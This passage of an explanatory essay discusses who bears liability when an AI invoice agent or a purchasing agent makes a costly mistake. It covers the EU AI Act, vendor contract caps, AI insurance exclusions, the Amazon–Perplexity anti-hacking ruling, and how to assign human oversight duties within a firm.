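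The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system and keep its logs. Anyone seriously affected by a high-risk system's decision can demand an explanation from the deployer. Authorities can fine a deployer that breaks these rules, but the money doesn't go to whoever suffered the loss. Like the Act's logging rules, these duties don't apply yet and normally wouldn't cover the invoice agent. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on compensation for harm from AI.

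Little of this law reaches a purely financial loss between two businesses:

| Law | Main target | Purely financial loss between businesses? |
|---|---|---|
| US contract and electronic-transactions law | The companies that made the contract | Yes |
| *Moffatt* | A company whose chatbot misinforms a customer | Possibly, but the case involved a consumer |
| *Mobley* | A vendor that takes over hiring functions | No |
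| AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Only alongside another valid claim |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and importers | No |
| AI Act | Deployers and suppliers of high-risk systems | No, authorities impose fines |

### What the vendor's contract leaves to the firm

For the wrong credit, the contract between the firm and the agent's supplier therefore matters more than any of the famous cases. Business software contracts commonly cap what the vendor has to pay, often at the fees from the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Some also include a warning that AI output may be wrong and leave the customer to check it.

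At $0.10 per action, the lower of the two Salesforce prices, the invented firm pays $200 a day, or $50,000 over 250 working days. If its customers returned none of the $72,000 from the drill and the supplier's liability were capped at one year's fees, the firm would lose at least $22,000, even if the supplier accepted all the blame. If the fault appeared after only 40 working days, the firm would have paid $8,000 in fees and could recover at most that amount. A cap based on past fees is therefore lowest while the agent is new, when the firm knows least about how it fails.

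The firm may have no contract with the model's developer. It would then have to claim from the agent's supplier, which would in turn claim from the developer under a contract that probably also caps liability. The Product Liability Directive forbids such limits on claims by injured people, but businesses don't get that protection.

A small customer can rarely persuade a large vendor to remove the cap. It may have more success with terms the vendor can easily meet, such as a week's notice before the model changes, access to the agent's transcripts, and help with investigations. In the drill, a week's notice would have given the owner time to test the new model on old tickets before the model issued any credits.

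### Insurance

Many companies assumed that their existing insurance policies covered mistakes by AI, because the policies didn't mention it. Insurers are now adding explicit exclusions. ISO, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three for generative AI in January 2026. Their definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create text or other responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so it would include the invoice agent's language model.

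These exclusions have received much of the attention, but they hardly affect the disputed invoice. They remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, none of which a wrong credit normally causes.

Exclusions in other policies matter more. The insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for three kinds of policy, including directors and officers insurance and errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. The exclusion applies to any use of AI and to the company's own AI procedures, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In July, it was unclear how many insurers would adopt exclusions of either type. Some may prefer to cover AI for a higher premium.

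In *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, the law firm Fenwick warns of "gap risk", the risk that no policy will cover a loss because insurers are narrowing several kinds of policy independently. Cover typically depends on the legal nature of the claim rather than on whether AI was involved. For example, a cyber policy might pay if an agent sends one customer's prices to another, while an errors and omissions policy might pay if the agent emails a customer wrong advice.

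Liability insurance also pays only for claims that others bring against the firm. A customer who receives $1,200 by mistake won't sue, so the loss is the firm's own. The firm should ask its insurer in writing whether any policy covers that loss, and whether any covers a customer's loss from relying on the agent's email.

### When the platform forbids outside agents

An agent can also get its principal into trouble on someone else's platform. Suppose the firm's clerk has a login for the customer's purchasing portal and lets the agent use it to check an order, but the portal's terms forbid automated access.

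A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity tested part of this question in 2026. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon alleged that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent, broke Amazon's terms and continued after several demands to stop. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

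In March, a district judge sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to stop, even though the customers had given permission. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier appeals case. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the principle of that case is that platforms can revoke an outside company's access whatever their users want. The argument for this is that a platform has to protect all its users, and one customer's consent doesn't make an unknown program safe for the others.

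On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on agents and the anti-hacking law. The judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a software tool, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling*. Perplexity itself therefore probably didn't access Amazon's computers in the statute's sense. The case has gone back to the lower court.

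The user's consent may thus protect an agent's developer from an anti-hacking claim, but the platform's terms still apply. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026), companies are likely to rely on those terms more. If it is the user who accesses the platform, the platform will most naturally bring a complaint about broken terms against the user. In the case of the clerk's visit to the purchasing portal, the complaint would be against the firm, which could lose its account or owe damages.

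The ruling may not apply to every product, either. Comet's assistant works in the customer's browser, although it sends screenshots to Perplexity. A court might treat an agent differently if it runs on its supplier's cloud computer. A firm can avoid the question by asking the platform for permission first.

The Perplexity ruling treats the software as its user's tool, while the *Mobley* order treats Workday as a participant in its customers' decisions. The two are compatible because they interpret different statutes. Whether a vendor shares liability with the deployer can therefore depend on which law applies.

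### Employer, supplier or registry

One position is that a deployer should answer for its agent as it does for an employee. An employer generally has to pay for harm its employees do in the course of their work, even if it hired and trained them carefully. A deployer likewise chose to use the agent, saves money by using it and decides what it may do. People harmed by the agent can also identify the deployer easily, but they may not know who supplied the agent. If they could claim only from the party at fault, they would have to investigate software they have never seen.

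The comparison with an employee has limits because an agent's supplier can change how it behaves by releasing an update. One faulty update can also cause the same mistake at thousands of deployers at once. Each deployer could test for it, but the supplier could fix it once for all of them.

The best argument for making liability follow control is that suppliers would have more reason to test each update if they had to pay for faults in the parts they control. Lin's hypothetical shows that if the law doesn't cover vendors, a vendor could knowingly sell a discriminatory tool and nobody would answer for intentional discrimination. However, control over an agent is hard to divide. In the disputed invoice, the head of billing set the permissions, the CRM's maker designed the search, and the agent's supplier decided what the agent should do when a search returns a single result.

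Blycha and colleagues believe that existing law needs new mechanisms. Current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They call this the "legal attribution gap".

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would register each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. It would attach machine-readable legal terms to each AI system, and software would check every action against those terms as it happens. Cancelling the agent's authority would work as a legal kill switch. They leave open whether deployers should be strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. They warn that strict liability could discourage the use of agents unless companies also get the means to manage and insure the risk.

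The proposal is ambitious but untested, and the paper lists empirical validation as an open question. It also lists participants outside the framework as a limitation. Honest companies would be the most likely to register.

### Two agents make a bad deal

These positions are easier to compare in a case where both sides use agents. Suppose the customer's purchasing agent is trying to renew 40 licences at $120 each, or $4,800 in total. The firm's sales agent offers "40 units" at $1,200 each, where a unit is a pack of ten licences. The purchasing agent misreads the offer and accepts, so the customer has ordered 400 licences for $48,000. The firm resells another company's software and has already paid $36,000 for the 360 extra licences, which it can't return.

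The customer pays $43,200 for licences it doesn't need if the contract stands, and the firm loses $36,000 if a court cancels it. Under US electronic-transactions law, the two agents could form this contract without a person being involved. The customer's best hope is the law of mistake, which may help if the firm had reason to know that the order was wrong.

It's unclear what a firm "knows" if only its agent read an order. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the court looked at what the programmer on the winning side had known and intended, and it rejected the argument that the trades were invalid because of a mistake. This approach works less well for agents, since nobody chooses their exact steps in advance. A court might instead ask whether the firm should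 have had a check for an order ten times the size of last year's.

If each deployer answers for its own agent, the customer is responsible for its purchasing agent's misreading and the seller for its agent's confusing offer. Both companies know immediately whom to negotiate with. But the rule doesn't determine how to divide the loss between them, and the law of mistake tends to put most of it on one company.

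Liability according to control could divide the loss more fairly. The supplier of the sales agent might pay part because the offer never gave the total number of licences, and the supplier of the purchasing agent might pay part because its agent misread the offer. But the investigation would involve two deployers, two agent suppliers and one or two model developers, each with only its own logs, and could easily cost more than $36,000.

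A registry would do little to identify the parties, because the two companies already know each other. But if it had listed a $10,000 limit on the purchasing agent's authority, the firm's system could have refused the agent's acceptance of a $48,000 offer. Regular trading partners can get the same protection by writing the limit into their contract and programming it into their systems. A registry would be more useful between strangers, or when nobody can tell who deployed an agent.

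On balance, the deployer should answer to outsiders first and then recover what it can from a supplier whose part of the system failed. The Product Liability Directive already does something similar for injured people, who can claim the full amount from any liable company and leave the companies to settle their shares. This is unfair to small deployers if a vendor's liability cap means they can recover almost nothing. That is a reason for deployers to negotiate the cap, and perhaps for legislators to restrict caps on losses from changes a vendor makes without notice, but outsiders still shouldn't have to work out which supplier to claim against.

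### The approver who had no control

A named approver can take the blame for an agent's mistake that they had no real chance to prevent. Suppose a manager approves an incorrect $12,000 credit. The screen showed only the agent's summary, the manager had already handled 200 requests that day, and the department had criticised slow approvals the month before. Everyone else can now point to the manager's name in the log.

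The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a nominal approver a "moral crumple zone". The approver absorbs the blame and protects the organisation and its suppliers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

The usual argument for naming an approver is that having no name would be worse. If nobody in particular approves a credit, nobody has a clear duty to question it, and an auditor has no one to ask. Approvers also have real power because they can refuse. This argument is convincing only if the firm makes it practical to refuse. The approver needs the contract and any amendments on the screen, enough time to read them, the training to understand them, and a manager who doesn't count refusals as poor performance. The AI Act sets a similar standard for high-risk systems, which would also be sensible for the invoice agent: deployers must ensure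 that the people overseeing these systems have competence, training, authority and support.

The results of the approval test with planted mistakes can help the firm judge individual cases. If its clerks catch only 12 of 20 wrong credits, even a careful employee will probably miss some, and the firm should redesign the screen or reduce the workload before it disciplines anyone. An approver who had the documents and plenty of time but accepted every request within four seconds is harder to excuse, but anyone who saw those approval times and did nothing shares the blame.

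### Duties for the invoice agent

The firm can settle most of this before anything goes wrong by assigning each duty to a person who is able to carry it out:

| Person | Duty | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Billing clerk | Use the agent only for licence disputes and report odd results | A simple way to report, without penalty |
| Approving manager | Compare the contract and invoice for each credit above the threshold | Source documents, time and the right to refuse |
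| Head of billing (owner) | Explain wrong credits, review refusals and samples, and decide when the agent may restart | The logs and the authority to change or retire the agent |
| Platform administrator | Apply the permissions and limits that the owner has approved | A written request for every change |
| Employee on call | Pause the agent after a serious alert | Authority to act without finding the owner first |
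| Legal department | Negotiate the supplier's terms and notify the supplier and insurer of losses | Prompt notice from the owner |
| Finance director | Decide how much loss the firm will accept | Measured error rates and the supplier's cap |

The head of billing shouldn't be the approving manager, because an owner who wants the agent to look successful has a reason to approve its work. Each person also needs a deputy, or their duties lapse when they're on holiday, as the random check did in the drill.

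For the disputed invoice, the head of billing has five working days to explain the credit in writing. The head of billing writes that the agent's permissions excluded the parent company's records, and that neither the clerk nor the model made the mistake. The administrator widens the permissions at the owner's request, and a clerk searches earlier credits for other customers with parent companies. The legal department decides whether to ask the customer for the $1,200. If the company doesn't recover the money, the loss comes out of the billing department's budget, because that department also gets the savings from using the agent.
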